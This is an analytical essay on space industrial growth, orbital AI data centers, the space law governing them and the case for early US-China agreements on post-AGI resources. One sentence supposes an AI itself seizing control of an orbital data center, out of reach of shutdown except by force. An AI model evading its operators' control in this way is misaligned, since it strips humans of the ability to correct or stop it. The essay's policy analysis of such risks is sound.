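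They calculate that the process takes about 20 years and requires landing 12 to 41 tons on the Moon. Landing 12 tons would produce an industry of 156 tons with 60 humanoid robots, while landing 41 tons would produce one of up to 40,000 tons with as many as 100,000 robots. They then assume the industry triples every year, starting from a fifth generation that uses 10¹⁵ joules annually. It would pass the energy use of the United States in 11 years and, by the same arithmetic, that of all humanity in about 12. They call the assessment very rough, and their model leaves out the cost of developing the technology and of paying the people who operate the early robots.

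### Counting the doublings

Once an industry can copy itself, the number of doublings it needs is log₂(final mass ÷ seed mass). A seed of 10⁹ kilograms, or a million tons, would need log₂(10¹⁴) ≈ 46.5 doublings to reach 10²³ kilograms, about a third of the mass of Mercury. That would take 46 or 47 years at one doubling a year, just under four years at one a month, and less than 11 months at one a week.

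Reaching even much smaller targets would change the balance of power. The table uses the collector design in Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013), which consists of sheets that weigh 3.9 kilograms per square meter, orbit about as far from the Sun as Mercury does, and turn a third of the sunlight into useful power. The table counts only the mass of the collectors, so a real industry would need more material.

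| Target | Mass of collectors | Doublings from a million-ton seed | Doublings from a 12-ton seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply as much power as humanity uses today | 22 million tons | 4.5 | 21 |
| Intercept one millionth of the Sun's output | 165 trillion tons | 27 | 44 |
| Intercept about 60 percent of the Sun's output | 100 million trillion tons | 46.5 | 63 |

Starting with 12 tons instead of a million adds about 16 doublings, which would delay a large space industry by only about 16 months if each doubling took a month, but by about 16 years if each took a year. The doubling time therefore matters more than the starting mass, and nobody has measured it for any industry off Earth.

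### Dismantling Mercury

Armstrong and Sandberg, who were then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, calculated how quickly a fully automated operation could take Mercury apart and turn it into a Dyson swarm. They made five main assumptions:

1. Solar collectors deliver a third of the energy that falls on them.
2. The operation starts with one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury.
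3. A tenth of the delivered energy lifts material off the planet, at about nine megajoules per kilogram. The rest goes into processing or is lost.
4. Turning the material into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years.
5. Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of the mass leaves in the last four years.

What doubles in this model is collector area, and with it the available power. Stone has described the five-year processing time as essentially the doubling time, but the doubling time is much shorter. Under these assumptions, one square meter of collector in orbit lifts enough material each year for about 136 more square meters, which start work five years later. If A(t) is the total area after t years, then

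dA/dt = 136 × A(t − 5)

Steady exponential growth at a rate r requires r = 136e^(−5r), which gives r ≈ 0.99 a year, so the area doubles about every eight months.

By the same equation, if each collector lifts only a tenth as much material, the doubling time rises from about eight months to thirteen or fourteen months, and the project takes roughly 50 years. If processing takes one year instead of five, the doubling time falls to about ten weeks and the project takes less than ten years. Faster factories would therefore help more than better solar cells. Armstrong and Sandberg do not model the growth of the mines, refineries and factories, so they implicitly assume in their 31-year estimate that this equipment keeps up with the collectors.

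Heat is a bigger problem for the plan. The blogger thequantummilkman points out in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that power sent to the planet eventually becomes waste heat there. If the surface received the Sun's whole output, it would reach about 97,000 K. Rock and iron melt at around 2,000 K, and the most heat-resistant known material melts at about 4,000 K. If waste heat equals the energy used for lifting, radiating it away takes about 850 years at 2,000 K or 50 years at 4,000 K. Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions allow for up to nine times as much waste heat, which would take up to nine times as long to radiate away.

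Lighter collectors would largely solve this problem. With sheets a hundredth as heavy, the builders would need only about 1 percent of Mercury, and the 850 years would fall to about 14. Even with the heavy sheets, a swarm that intercepts a millionth of the Sun's output would need about a millionth of the planet, and Mercury could radiate the heat from lifting that material in about 12 hours. Heat might prevent anyone from dismantling the whole planet in 31 years, but it would do little to stop a first mover from becoming overwhelmingly powerful.

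An older objection, about the energy needed to break up Mercury, is weaker. Popular Science's *Why Turning Mercury Into a Dyson Sphere to Harvest Solar Energy* reports a calculation that the solar collectors would take 174 years to recover that energy. A nearly complete swarm of collectors would recover it far sooner, because the Sun emits that much energy in about 80 minutes.

### Stone's estimate

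Stone expects construction of a Dyson swarm to begin between 2035 and 2060, depending mostly on when transformative AI arrives, and to take between 20 and 60 years. He thinks builders would mine asteroids because they would be unlikely to dismantle Mercury. He bases his range mainly on his own unpublished version of Armstrong and Sandberg's model, which adds the cost of refining and tries other orbits and construction times.

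When a reader asked why he was so confident in both ends of the range, Stone conceded that it was a subjective opinion he had not justified well. The lower end looks especially doubtful because he has also suggested that machines might turn asteroid material into collectors in days or weeks. With delays that short, the job could take far less than 20 years unless something else slowed it down. Another critic doubted the whole scenario, comparing today's space-mining researchers to a medieval blacksmith who hopes to build a gigafactory. That comparison is fair for 2026, but it is a weaker objection to a forecast that assumes AI will first do decades of engineering research in a few years.

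### Which bottlenecks more intelligence would relax

AI would help most with controlling machines in space. A radio signal takes about 2.5 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, which a skilled operator can manage, but operators on Earth could not run an asteroid mine through delays of many minutes. The plan by Metzger and colleagues therefore had to wait for robots to become autonomous. Using forecasts from the 1990s and 2000s, they expected robots with the learning ability of a mouse by 2030, which is all the plan requires by the end of the lunar phase. Transformative AI would remove this constraint almost completely.

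Launch costs depend heavily on how small AI can make the seed. Metzger and colleagues assume that landing one kilogram on the Moon requires launching four into low Earth orbit. At the Falcon Heavy's price of roughly $1,500 a kilogram, launching enough mass to land a 12-ton seed would cost about $72 million. For a million-ton seed, the cost would be $6 trillion, or $40 billion if SpaceX's Starship reached the company's target of about $10 a kilogram. Shrinking the seed could therefore cut launch costs by a much larger factor than cheaper rockets would, and AI should be good at this kind of design problem.

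Chips are harder to make because they require very precise machinery and very pure materials, though AI can design them quickly. Early lunar chips could be cruder than those from Earth, and the industry might be able to import better ones for longer than Metzger and colleagues expect. If chips made up a millionth of its mass, an industry of 22 million tons could double by importing 22 tons of chips. At 165 trillion tons, it would need 165 million tons of chips to double again, so by then it would have to make its own.

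Scarce elements would slow growth in some places. The Moon's known supplies of hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen are mostly in polar ice, and Metzger and colleagues want industry to move to the asteroids before that ice runs short. Stone thinks the limit on growth might be a rare material for computers or the argon that some spacecraft engines use as propellant. AI could find substitutes for some scarce materials, but making plastics on the Moon would still require carbon.

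Nobody has run a metal refinery or a solar cell factory on another world. When Metzger and colleagues wrote, NASA had field-tested only basic equipment for extracting oxygen, on a volcano in Hawaii. Simulation can rule out many bad designs, and AI could learn more than people do from each trial. But lunar dust will wear out bearings in ways no one has seen, and it takes time to find out how.

Travel adds to the delay. The Moon is a few days away, but NASA's MESSENGER spacecraft took more than six years to enter orbit around Mercury, partly because it had to save fuel. A spacecraft with plenty of energy could go faster, but an industry could not keep doubling every month if spare parts took a year to arrive. Rapid growth therefore probably has to happen within compact clusters that make nearly everything locally. This makes the Moon look like a better place to start than the asteroid belt,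 where sunlight is also about 50 times weaker than at Mercury.

### How much warning governments would get

If transformative AI arrives in 2047, the superforecasters' median for a similar milestone, Metzger and colleagues' 20 years of lunar development could begin then. After 12 more years of threefold growth, space industry would use more energy than Earth does today by the late 2070s. If AI instead arrives in 2032, and engineers land a 12-ton seed three years later that doubles every month from the start, space industry would reach the same level before the end of 2036. The second case requires a doubling time that no heavy industry has achieved, and nobody has yet built heavy industry in space. This seems unlikely, but transformative AI would make past growth rates a poor guide.

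In either case, most of the growth comes late. After ten doublings, a 12-ton seed has become about 12,000 tons of equipment, which might still look like an ordinary mining project. Forethought's possible trigger for an if-then agreement is a space economy 1 percent as large as Earth's. If Earth's economy stays the same size, the space economy would then need only 6.6 more doublings to match it. That would give governments more than six years to act at one doubling a year, but less than seven months at one doubling a month.

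## Data centers in orbit and the law that applies to them

AI companies already plan to move some industry off Earth, though in a much simpler form than self-replicating factories. An orbital data center is a satellite or group of satellites that runs computing hardware on solar power. Companies would build the satellites on Earth, launch them and discard them after about five years. On November 25, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved the largest of these plans, SpaceX's Starmind, which could have up to one million satellites. In *To ODC or not to ODC*, Shi and Christensen (2026) counted just over 15,000 active satellites in May, so Starmind could multiply that number more than 60-fold.

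### What the FCC approved

SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 25, 2033, and needs no more than that until the same date in 2035, when it must have 10 percent of the total, or 100,000. It needs half by 2038 and all by 2040. Smith (2026) explains in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* that the FCC sets such deadlines so that license holders don't disadvantage others who want the same frequencies. The intervals match those that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, adopted for large constellations in 2019.

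Starmind satellites would exchange data with SpaceX's Starlink network by laser, which requires no radio license. According to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026), the radio license covers only a backup link, so that operators can track a satellite, check its condition and send it commands if the lasers fail. SpaceX may not interfere with other users of those frequencies and has to accept interference from them. A February notice from the FCC (2026) shows that SpaceX itself had asked for these terms.

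The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for the two lowest of six altitude bands, both below 600 kilometers. Before using the other four, which start at 686 kilometers, SpaceX must submit a final plan. The agency normally wants dead satellites in this region to re-enter the atmosphere within five years. SpaceX wants the option of moving some to other orbits around Earth or into orbit around the Sun, and the FCC put off deciding whether to allow this. SpaceX must also report twice a year on how many satellites are in orbit, how many have re-entered and how often operators acted to avoid a close approach.

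The FCC ruled that effects on the environment and on astronomy lie outside its jurisdiction. The American Astronomical Society objected that no other licensing agency can consider astronomy either. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives the size of each satellite as 70 to 75 meters. The astronomers expect satellites this large to stay bright for longer in the higher orbits.

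About eight weeks earlier, the FCC had voted to exempt satellite licensing from the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they act (SatNews, *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews*, 2026). When the FCC proposed the change in 2025, it argued that the effects of space operations fall entirely outside US jurisdiction. That argument is hard to accept for satellites that burn up in the atmosphere. Morgan Lewis' *Orbital Data Centers Could Put National Environmental Policy Act to the Test* (2026) predicts that legal challenges will depend partly on whether the act can apply to a federal decision about activity in space.

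Shi and Christensen of the Secure World Foundation, which works on the safe use of space, think the FCC's standards don't suit constellations this large. If SpaceX disposes of 99 percent of a million satellites properly, 10,000 dead ones will remain in orbit. A collision risk of one in 1,000 per satellite would mean about 1,000 collisions across all million satellites. Shi and Christensen recommended partial approvals, no waivers and phased deployment. SpaceX told the FCC that it would start on a smaller scale and take part in studies of atmospheric effects.

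### Rival projects

Shi and Christensen list nine projects that have announced a size.

| Project | Country | Planned satellites |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (Starmind) | United States | 1,000,000 |
| Starcloud | United States | 88,000 |
| Blue Origin (Project Sunrise) | United States | 51,600 |
| Cowboy Space (Stampede) | United States | 20,000 |
| ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab (Three-Body Computing Constellation) | China | 2,800 |
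| Google and Planet (Project Suncatcher) | United States | 81 |
| Beijing Orbital Twilight Technology | China | 16 |
| TakeMe2Space | India | 6 |
| Space Compass | Japan | 3 or more |

American companies account for more than 99 percent of these satellites, and SpaceX alone for 86 percent. The FCC has so far approved only SpaceX's application. But a filing costs little, and some of the smaller projects have already launched hardware. Three-Body has 12 satellites in orbit and has run Alibaba's Qwen3 model on them, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026). Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite with one Nvidia H100 chip in 2025. More companies may follow. *Orbital data centres can complement terrestrial data centres* (Rousseau and Sherrington, 2026) mentions reported talks between OpenAI and the rocket maker Stoke Space.

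Cost may not determine whether China continues building data centers in orbit. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space Based Data Center Architectures* (2026) describes Three-Body as part of a broader military and intelligence strategy. Armed forces will pay far more than a chatbot company for computing close to their satellites. Beijing Orbital Twilight reportedly has access to $8.4 billion in credit, which is a large amount for 16 satellites.

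### What computing in orbit would cost

The main attraction of putting data centers in orbit is steady sunlight. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit follows the line between day and night, so it is almost always in sunlight. In their Forethought analysis, Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse estimate that a solar panel there produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on Earth. An orbital data center also needs no connection to the power grid, for which data centers in many parts of the United States can wait up to five years.

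The table shows Parrack and Moorhouse's estimates of the cost of one gigawatt of computing over five years. The two cheaper orbital cases assume lighter hardware as well as cheaper launches.

| Location and power supply | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Earth, solar with gas backup | $36.8 billion |
| Earth, grid | $37.6 billion |
| Earth, off-grid with full battery storage | $42.5 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | $48.2 billion |
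| Orbit, launch at $100 per kilogram | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kilogram | $30.3 billion |

Computing hardware accounts for $25.6 billion in every row, which limits the savings from moving. If the launch price fell from today's roughly $1,500 a kilogram to $100, orbit would be only about 5 percent cheaper than the best option on Earth. Power alone becomes competitive at a higher launch price. Solar power in orbit would match off-grid solar on Earth at about $250 a kilogram, and would beat every present source of power on Earth at about $50.

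Whether prices fall that far depends on how often SpaceX can reuse its Starship rocket:

cost per kilogram = (booster cost ÷ booster flights + ship cost ÷ ship flights + cost of operations) ÷ payload

Parrack and Moorhouse's figures imply costs of about $60 million for a booster, $30 million for a ship (the upper stage that reaches orbit), and $5 million for operations per flight. If both parts fly ten times and each flight carries 150 tons, a flight costs $14 million, or about $93 per kilogram. If SpaceX reuses only the booster, the cost is about $228 per kilogram, too expensive for orbital computing to compete. When Parrack and Moorhouse wrote in May, SpaceX had reflown a booster but had never caught or reflown a ship.

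#### Heat and broken chips

People often assume that cooling rules the idea out. A satellite in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it, so it needs large panels. A panel that radiates from both faces sheds, per square meter,

2εσT⁴ − heat absorbed from the Sun and Earth

where T is its temperature in kelvins, σ the Stefan-Boltzmann constant and ε a measure of how well its surface radiates. At 20°C it would emit about 770 watts and absorb about 248, according to a reader who corrected the original calculation. One gigawatt would therefore need about 1.9 square kilometers of panel. Parrack agreed that the original formula contained a mistake, and put the effect at about 1 percent of total cost.

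A radiator's weight matters more than its area. Parrack and Moorhouse expect carbon-fiber radiators to shed around 175 watts per kilogram, compared with 13 for those on the International Space Station. Radiators that shed a gigawatt of heat would weigh about 5,700 tons instead of 77,000. At $100 a kilogram, launching them would cost about $0.6 billion instead of $7.7 billion. (Parrack and Moorhouse put the saving at $3.5 billion, about half of what these numbers imply.) Nobody has flown radiators this light at this scale, but Parrack and Moorhouse have good reason to expect improvement, since radiators shed much more heat when they run warmer than the station's do.

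Broken chips may be a bigger problem. Technicians can replace them on Earth, but in orbit they stay broken, and the solar panels and radiators that served them go to waste. Parrack and Moorhouse assume a loss of 9 percent a year, which leaves 0.91⁵ ≈ 62 percent of the original computing power after five years. They therefore add 38 percent to the cost of everything except chips. That looks too high if the operator cares only about the total work done, because on average about 20 percent of the computing power is missing over the five years, and 25 percent more hardware would make up for it.

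The 9 percent failure rate could be too low. It comes from a cluster of 16,384 chips at Meta that had 419 hardware failures in 54 days. Counting all of those failures gives a rate of about 17 percent a year. The lower figure presumably leaves out failures in cables and other parts, but nobody could repair those in orbit either.

#### What critics of the estimate say

Several readers with technical knowledge thought Parrack and Moorhouse had been too optimistic about data centers in orbit. One understood the model to allow about $4 billion per gigawatt for satellite bodies, propulsion, navigation and laser links, which would be around a hundredth of what competitive suppliers charge today. A 50 percent overrun on that item would eliminate orbit's cost advantage at launch prices of $100 a kilogram, and a threefold overrun would do so at $50. This is probably the most damaging criticism, though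 SpaceX builds far more satellites than those suppliers do.

The same reader objected to giving chips the same five-year life on Earth and in orbit. An owner on Earth can keep old chips running, sell them or replace them early, while a satellite has to come down on schedule whatever its chips are still worth. Another reader cited a study that puts the cost of cooling on Earth at about $0.7 billion per gigawatt, compared with the $2.5 billion to $3 billion that Parrack and Moorhouse used. If the lower figure is right, cooling in orbit is probably not cheaper, though it still wouldn't make orbital data centers uneconomical. The second reader added, in orbit's favor, that storing 80 hours of power for 100 gigawatts of off-grid data centers would take 8 terawatt-hours of batteries, several years of current world production.

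#### When it could matter

Orbital data centers would suit running AI models better than training them. A satellite can process separate requests from users with only a few milliseconds of added delay. Training a large model is harder because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results, and today's laser links between satellites are far too slow for this. Google hopes to overcome this by flying satellites a kilometer or less apart.

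In Parrack and Moorhouse's slow scenario, SpaceX launches about 4 gigawatts of computing in 2031. In their fast scenario, up to 100 gigawatts are running in orbit by the end of 2030. That would require more than 10,000 Starship launches in 2028, but American regulators currently allow 145 a year, enough for about half a gigawatt. They conclude that orbital data centers are unlikely to provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030 but could account for much of its growth later in the 2030s. This assumes that transformative AI has not arrived by then. If it has, demand for computing might rise sharply and the engineering might get easier, but chips could still be in short supply.

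SpaceX asked the FCC to act quickly on the project but told investors that the work involved "significant technical complexity and unproven technologies", as Shi and Christensen point out. To meet its final deadline, SpaceX might have to add 500,000 satellites in two years, or nearly 700 a day. It launched about 2,500 Starlink satellites in all of 2025.

### Harder to steal, easier to destroy

Nobody can walk into an orbital data center, which removes two of the hardest threats to valuable AI models: dishonest employees and intruders who reach the machines. Hackers could still attack the ground stations, the control center or the factory. In 2022, for example, attackers used Viasat's ground systems to disable thousands of its satellite modems across Europe.

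Satellites are easy to see, but destroying them one at a time makes little economic sense at present because an anti-satellite weapon costs tens of millions of dollars and a replacement satellite costs a few million. An attacker with few satellites of its own could instead release debris into a crowded orbital band and threaten everything there. Jamming is cheaper and has already partly worked. In 2026, Iran's jammers caused Starlink to lose more than 80 percent of its data packets in some places. SpaceX cut the loss to around 10 percent in some areas but never fully restored service.

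On balance, Parrack and Moorhouse expect data centers in orbit to be safer for storing secrets than those on Earth, but worse for running services that must never fail. Their isolation, which protects against theft, would also keep inspectors out.

### Whether orbit is beyond the law

Some commentators fear that orbit is a legal vacuum for data centers. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, warns that orbit could become "a tax haven for data". JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) argues that lawyers are relying on an outdated framework, the 1967 Outer Space Treaty.

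Existing space treaties cover satellites. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires "the appropriate State Party" to authorize and continually supervise a company's activities in space, but the treaty doesn't define "appropriate". Under Article VIII, the state that registers a space object has jurisdiction and control over it, much as a country has jurisdiction over ships that fly its flag. The Registration Convention of 1975 adds that only a launching state may register an object, meaning a state that launches it, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility. If there are several launching states, they must agree on which of them will register it.

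Ordinary laws also apply in orbit. Many privacy laws depend on who the data is about, so they apply wherever the computer is. *Will In-Space Data Centers Take Privacy Laws Beyond Earth?* (Giannoni-Crystal, 2026) gives the example of a New York law that requires companies to report breaches of New York residents' private information. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can cover any company that offers services to people in the EU. *In orbit* (Lupi and de Sá e Frade, 2026) is therefore right that these data centers are "not in a regulatory vacuum", although enforcement is harder.

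#### Choosing a lenient state

A company might look for a lenient country in which to register its satellites, as many shipowners do for their ships. It would have less choice than a shipowner, because only a launching state can register a satellite and most cheap launches will probably take place in the United States. The United States would then license the launch and share liability for damage, whichever country registered the satellite. But a subsidiary in a lenient country could buy the launch and ask that country to register the satellites. Lawyers disagree about whether a private purchase makes the buyer's country a launching state.

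The United States licenses launches, radio use and remote sensing but has no specific rules for newer activities such as AI data centers in orbit, as the technology policy site Project DISCO notes. In March 2026 the Office of Space Commerce proposed a voluntary certification process for such activities, but Congress has not given the office power to require it. Leading members of the House Science Committee have accused the FCC of exceeding its authority over space safety. No American agency is clearly responsible for supervising what these data centers run, even though Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires continuing supervision.

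#### Inspection, data and exports

Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty lets states visit one another's stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, but it doesn't cover satellites in orbit. A government that suspected a satellite of running a dangerous model could photograph it from nearby, but the photographs wouldn't show what software it was running. The government would have to rely on the state that registered the satellite or on records kept on the ground. Any treaty that enforced limits on AI by inspecting data centers would need a separate provision for those in orbit.

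Data protection law is also unclear about processing in orbit. Lupi and de Sá e Frade say it is uncertain whether a European's personal data has legally left the EU when a satellite registered elsewhere processes it. If it has, the company needs safeguards that are awkward to apply to automatic processing in real time. Even a clear rule may be hard to enforce. A 2024 report for the EU's data protection board described enforcement against companies with no property in the EU as "very difficult, if not impossible". In 2025 the Italian regulator ordered restrictions on DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot company with no EU presence. App stores removed the app, but Italians could still use the website.

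American export rules generally don't count a launch into space as an export, though handing control of a satellite to a foreigner can count as one. A foreign customer who only rents time on the satellite's chips receives neither the chips nor the satellite, so the rental is hard to treat as an export. The same difficulty arises with data centers on Earth.

#### Seizing a satellite or switching it off

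Police with a warrant can enter a data center on the ground and remove the servers or have the power cut, but they cannot do this to a satellite with its own solar panels. A court can still seize the operator's ground stations, money and control center, or order its managers to send a shutdown command. If another state captured or disabled the satellite, it would violate the registry state's rights under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, and the registry state might treat the act as an attack.

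In practice, whoever controls the command link can switch the system off. This makes the backup radio link in the Starmind license important, and it is odd that the link has no legal protection against interference from other authorized users. If an operator lost control altogether, because of a fault, a hacker or the AI itself, governments could only use force or wait for the satellite to fail.

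### An example with three countries

Suppose an American company owns satellites on the registry of the United Arab Emirates. It launched them from Florida and uses them to run a medical AI model for hospitals in Germany.

The Emirates has jurisdiction over the satellites because it registered them. The United States can regulate the owner, and it is also a launching state. Either could claim to be the "appropriate" state under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, and nothing in the treaty stops both from supervising the company. The GDPR applies because the company serves people in the EU, although Germany has no authority over the satellites. The EU's AI Act can also apply because people in the EU use the model's output.

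Suppose the model leaks patient records and the company refuses to stop running it. Without physical access to the satellites, German regulators can still fine the company, order the hospitals to stop using the service, and shut any ground station the company has in Germany. If the company has no property in the EU, it may never pay the fine, but it will still lose its German customers.

Germany would need help from the Emirates or the United States to have the model switched off for customers outside Germany. An American court could order the company to shut it down and punish managers who refused. If the Emirates ordered the company to keep it running, the treaty would have no rule for which order takes precedence. The engineers would probably obey the country they were in.

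Space law would give little help to patients harmed by an orbital data center. The Liability Convention of 1972 makes launching states pay for physical damage, regardless of fault if it happens on Earth, so it would cover a satellite falling on a hospital. Lupi and de Sá e Frade note that these rules don't cover purely economic losses, and they weren't designed for leaked records or service failures.

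### The case that existing law is enough

Many space lawyers see no need for a new body of law. Mondaq's *Navigating the Challenges of Data Center Growth* calls the law on satellites "relatively well established" after more than 60 years. Bloomberg Law's *'Digital Flag State' Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* proposes that regulators read Article VIII to cover a satellite's data as well as its hardware. A satellite licensed in the United States would then count as US territory for privacy and export control. A 1998 agreement set a precedent by giving each International Space Station partner jurisdiction over its own modules.

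The example supports much of this view. Three governments had some leverage over the company, and a stubborn company with servers in an uncooperative country on Earth would have given them about as much trouble. Operators will also depend on Earth for some time. Giannoni-Crystal expects privacy enforcement to remain feasible while operators need ground stations, assets or customers on Earth, but thinks better links between satellites could eventually weaken it. Even then, governments could threaten a company's income from customers on Earth.

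A digital flag rule would help less with enforcement across borders. It would confirm the registry state's power, which is little use to Germany if that state has no interest in using it. None of these proposals addresses how much of an orbit one country's companies may fill.

### Allocating orbit through a radio license

Formally, the FCC gave SpaceX no territory, which Article II of the Outer Space Treaty would not allow. The Space Review has objected that the orbits companies want to fill do not belong to the United States. The license also doesn't exclude other operators. The FCC can approve rivals for the same altitudes, and a Chinese operator needs only its own government's permission, plus ITU coordination if it uses radio.

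The satellites will nonetheless take up room. A circular orbit 700 kilometers up is about 44,400 kilometers long. A dawn-dusk ring at that height, with satellites 10 kilometers apart, would hold about 4,400, so a million satellites would need about 225 rings. Operators can stack rings at different heights, so this would not fill all of low orbit, but latecomers would have to plan around the existing satellites. Stone and colleagues' estimates of soft lock-out suggest that a well-funded rival could afford to do so, but a smaller country might not. *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* (Boucher, 2026) reports that the first Starmind satellites would fly just below Canadian ones. Under Article IX, Canada could request consultations if it expected harmful interference, but it could not veto the plan.

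The procedure is a troubling precedent for people who worry about larger claims in space. A national regulator approved by far the largest constellation in history through a license for a backup radio link. Agency staff issued it under delegated authority (indicated by the "DA" in the order's number), without a vote of the commissioners. Other countries can do the same for their own companies, and no international body limits the total number of satellites. Shi and Christensen warn that FCC and ITU procedures deal mainly with radio interference and may miss physical crowding, especially when satellites communicate by laser. The approval lends support to MacAskill and Moorhouse's concern that a routine decision on asteroid mining could settle much larger questions.

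The license is a weaker precedent for permanent control. SpaceX has to use what it asked for or risk losing it, and it still needs approval of its debris plans for four of the six altitude bands. Satellites below 600 kilometers have a working life of five years and mostly re-enter the atmosphere within five more, so if a later US government stopped SpaceX from launching replacements, most of them would be gone within about ten years.

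## Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

When the FCC approved Starmind, SpaceX already launched more satellites than anyone else. Advocates of early space governance want governments to settle much larger claims before anyone can tell who will lead. A state may agree to share while it still fears losing, but it probably won't once it has won.

### Three versions of the veil

Parties behind a veil of ignorance choose rules before knowing which position they will occupy. Writers use the idea in three different ways.

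The moral version is a thought experiment. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own class, wealth or talents. The economist John Harsanyi had proposed a similar test in the 1950s. Harsanyi's chooser has an equal chance of being any of the n people in a society, and so picks the rule with the highest average welfare:

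(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) ÷ n

Rawls thought people behind the veil of ignorance would have no basis for assigning probabilities, and would choose the rule that is best for whoever ends up worst off. Whether or not people can assign probabilities, the purpose of the veil is to test whether a rule is fair, and everyone counts, including people with no power to object.

The constitutional version concerns real people who know who they are. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that selfish people can agree on general, lasting rules because they can't foresee which side of later disputes they will be on. Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan later called this a "veil of uncertainty". For example, a politician who expects to spend half a career in opposition has a selfish reason to protect the opposition's rights. In 1989 the political scientist Oran Young applied the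 idea to treaties, arguing that governments agree more easily when they can't predict how the benefits will be divided.

The AI version depends on uncertainty about a single contest. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, pointed out that nobody could be sure when or where advanced AI would arrive, or who would build it. Most actors value extra wealth less as they get richer, so most would gain from an insurance-like scheme that redistributed some of the winnings.

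The longer a rule lasts, the harder it is for each party to predict whether it will gain or lose from the rule (the "constitutional veil"), because winners and losers keep changing places. Lock-in would end this turnover. A first mover with a permanent lead never has to worry about being on the losing side, so making a space treaty last longer does little to make its terms fairer. Uncertainty about who will win does help, but only until someone has won.

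### The argument for an early deal

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the idea to the United States and China. Their argument has four premises.

1. Neither country can be sure of winning the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.
2. Each would rather have a guaranteed share of the resources that follow than gamble on getting all of them. A sure 20 percent, they say, is worth more than a 20 percent chance of 100 percent.
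3. The two countries can make an agreement that binds whichever of them wins.
4. The winner will have no reason to share after winning, so the agreement has to come first.

They also make the comparison for the leader, for whom a guaranteed 80 percent of the resources is better than an 80 percent chance of getting all of them. If both countries think the United States has an 80 percent chance of winning, they can agree that it will get 80 percent of the resources and China will get 20 percent. Each country then gets as much as it would expect on average from competing, without the risk of ending up with almost nothing.

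The third premise is doubtful, since the winner might be strong enough to break its promise. If we assume for now that it would keep its word, whether the second premise is true depends on how much each side values having more.

### What a guaranteed share is worth

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay by Moorhouse, gives an example. Each side has 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, the winner ends up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. A side with probability p of winning should accept any guaranteed amount that it values more than this gamble. The smallest such amount depends on its utility function, which describes how much it values each quantity of resources:

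- Linear: 10,000p + (1 − p)
- Square root: (100p + 1 − p)²
- Logarithmic: 10^(4p)

The table shows these amounts as shares of 10,000 units.

| How the side values resources | 20% chance of winning | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: twice as much is twice as good | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Square root: four times as much is twice as good | 4.3% | 25.5% | 64.3% |
| Logarithmic: every tenfold increase is equally good | 0.06% | 1% | 15.8% |

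A side with linear utility doesn't care whether it gets a guaranteed 20 percent share or a 20 percent chance of everything. A side with logarithmic utility would trade the same 20 percent chance for about 6 units out of 10,000. At even odds, two logarithmic sides need only 200 units between them to prefer a deal, which leaves 9,800 to bargain over. Two square-root sides have about half the total to bargain over, and two linear sides have nothing.

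Moorhouse uses the logarithmic function. Eric Drexler also favors it for very large quantities. His *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* gives the example that going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. That seems about right for a household, but it is largely a guess whether it describes a government.

The logarithmic result also depends heavily on the loser being nearly ruined. If the loser kept 1,000 units and the winner got 9,000, then at even odds each side with logarithmic utility would accept no less than 30 percent, instead of 1 percent. Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse think rivals could most likely overcome a first mover's lead in space. If they are right, governments have much less to insure against than the example suggests.

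### Lopsided odds and overconfidence

Suppose both sides agree that the United States has an 80 percent chance of winning. If both have logarithmic utility, they would still accept an even split. If both have square-root utility, the United States would reject an even split because it would want at least 64.3 percent. China would accept as little as 4.3 percent, so many unequal splits would still suit both. Moorhouse calculates that two sides with logarithmic utility would accept an even split as long as each has between about an 8 and a 92 percent chance of winning. With square-root utility, the range is only about 30 to 70 percent.

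These calculations assume that the two sides agree on the odds. If each thinks its own chance is 80 percent, they may demand more than there is:

| How both sides value resources | Smallest combined demand if each expects an 80% chance |
|---|---|
| Linear | 160% |
| Square root | 129% |
| Logarithmic | 32% |

Only the logarithmic deal survives, and even that fails if the loser would keep 1,000 units, because each side then demands 58 percent.

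Both sides are quite likely to overestimate their chances of winning. The political scientist James Fearon argued that two states with perfect information should always prefer bargaining to war, but governments keep their best AI work secret and have reasons to exaggerate it. Sharing information would make it clearer who is ahead, which would reduce the uncertainty that encourages both sides to agree early. It could still make a deal easier, because two sides that each expect to win may have nothing to trade until they agree on the odds, even at 80–20.

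Overconfidence can occasionally help rivals reach a deal. In a comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026), Moorhouse's forum post about the essay, a reader suggests that the United States and China build one superintelligence together and teach it from both Western and Chinese texts. Each government presumably believes that honest reflection would vindicate its own values. Each might therefore have a reason to sign because it expects to get most of what it wants, even though at least one of them would be wrong.

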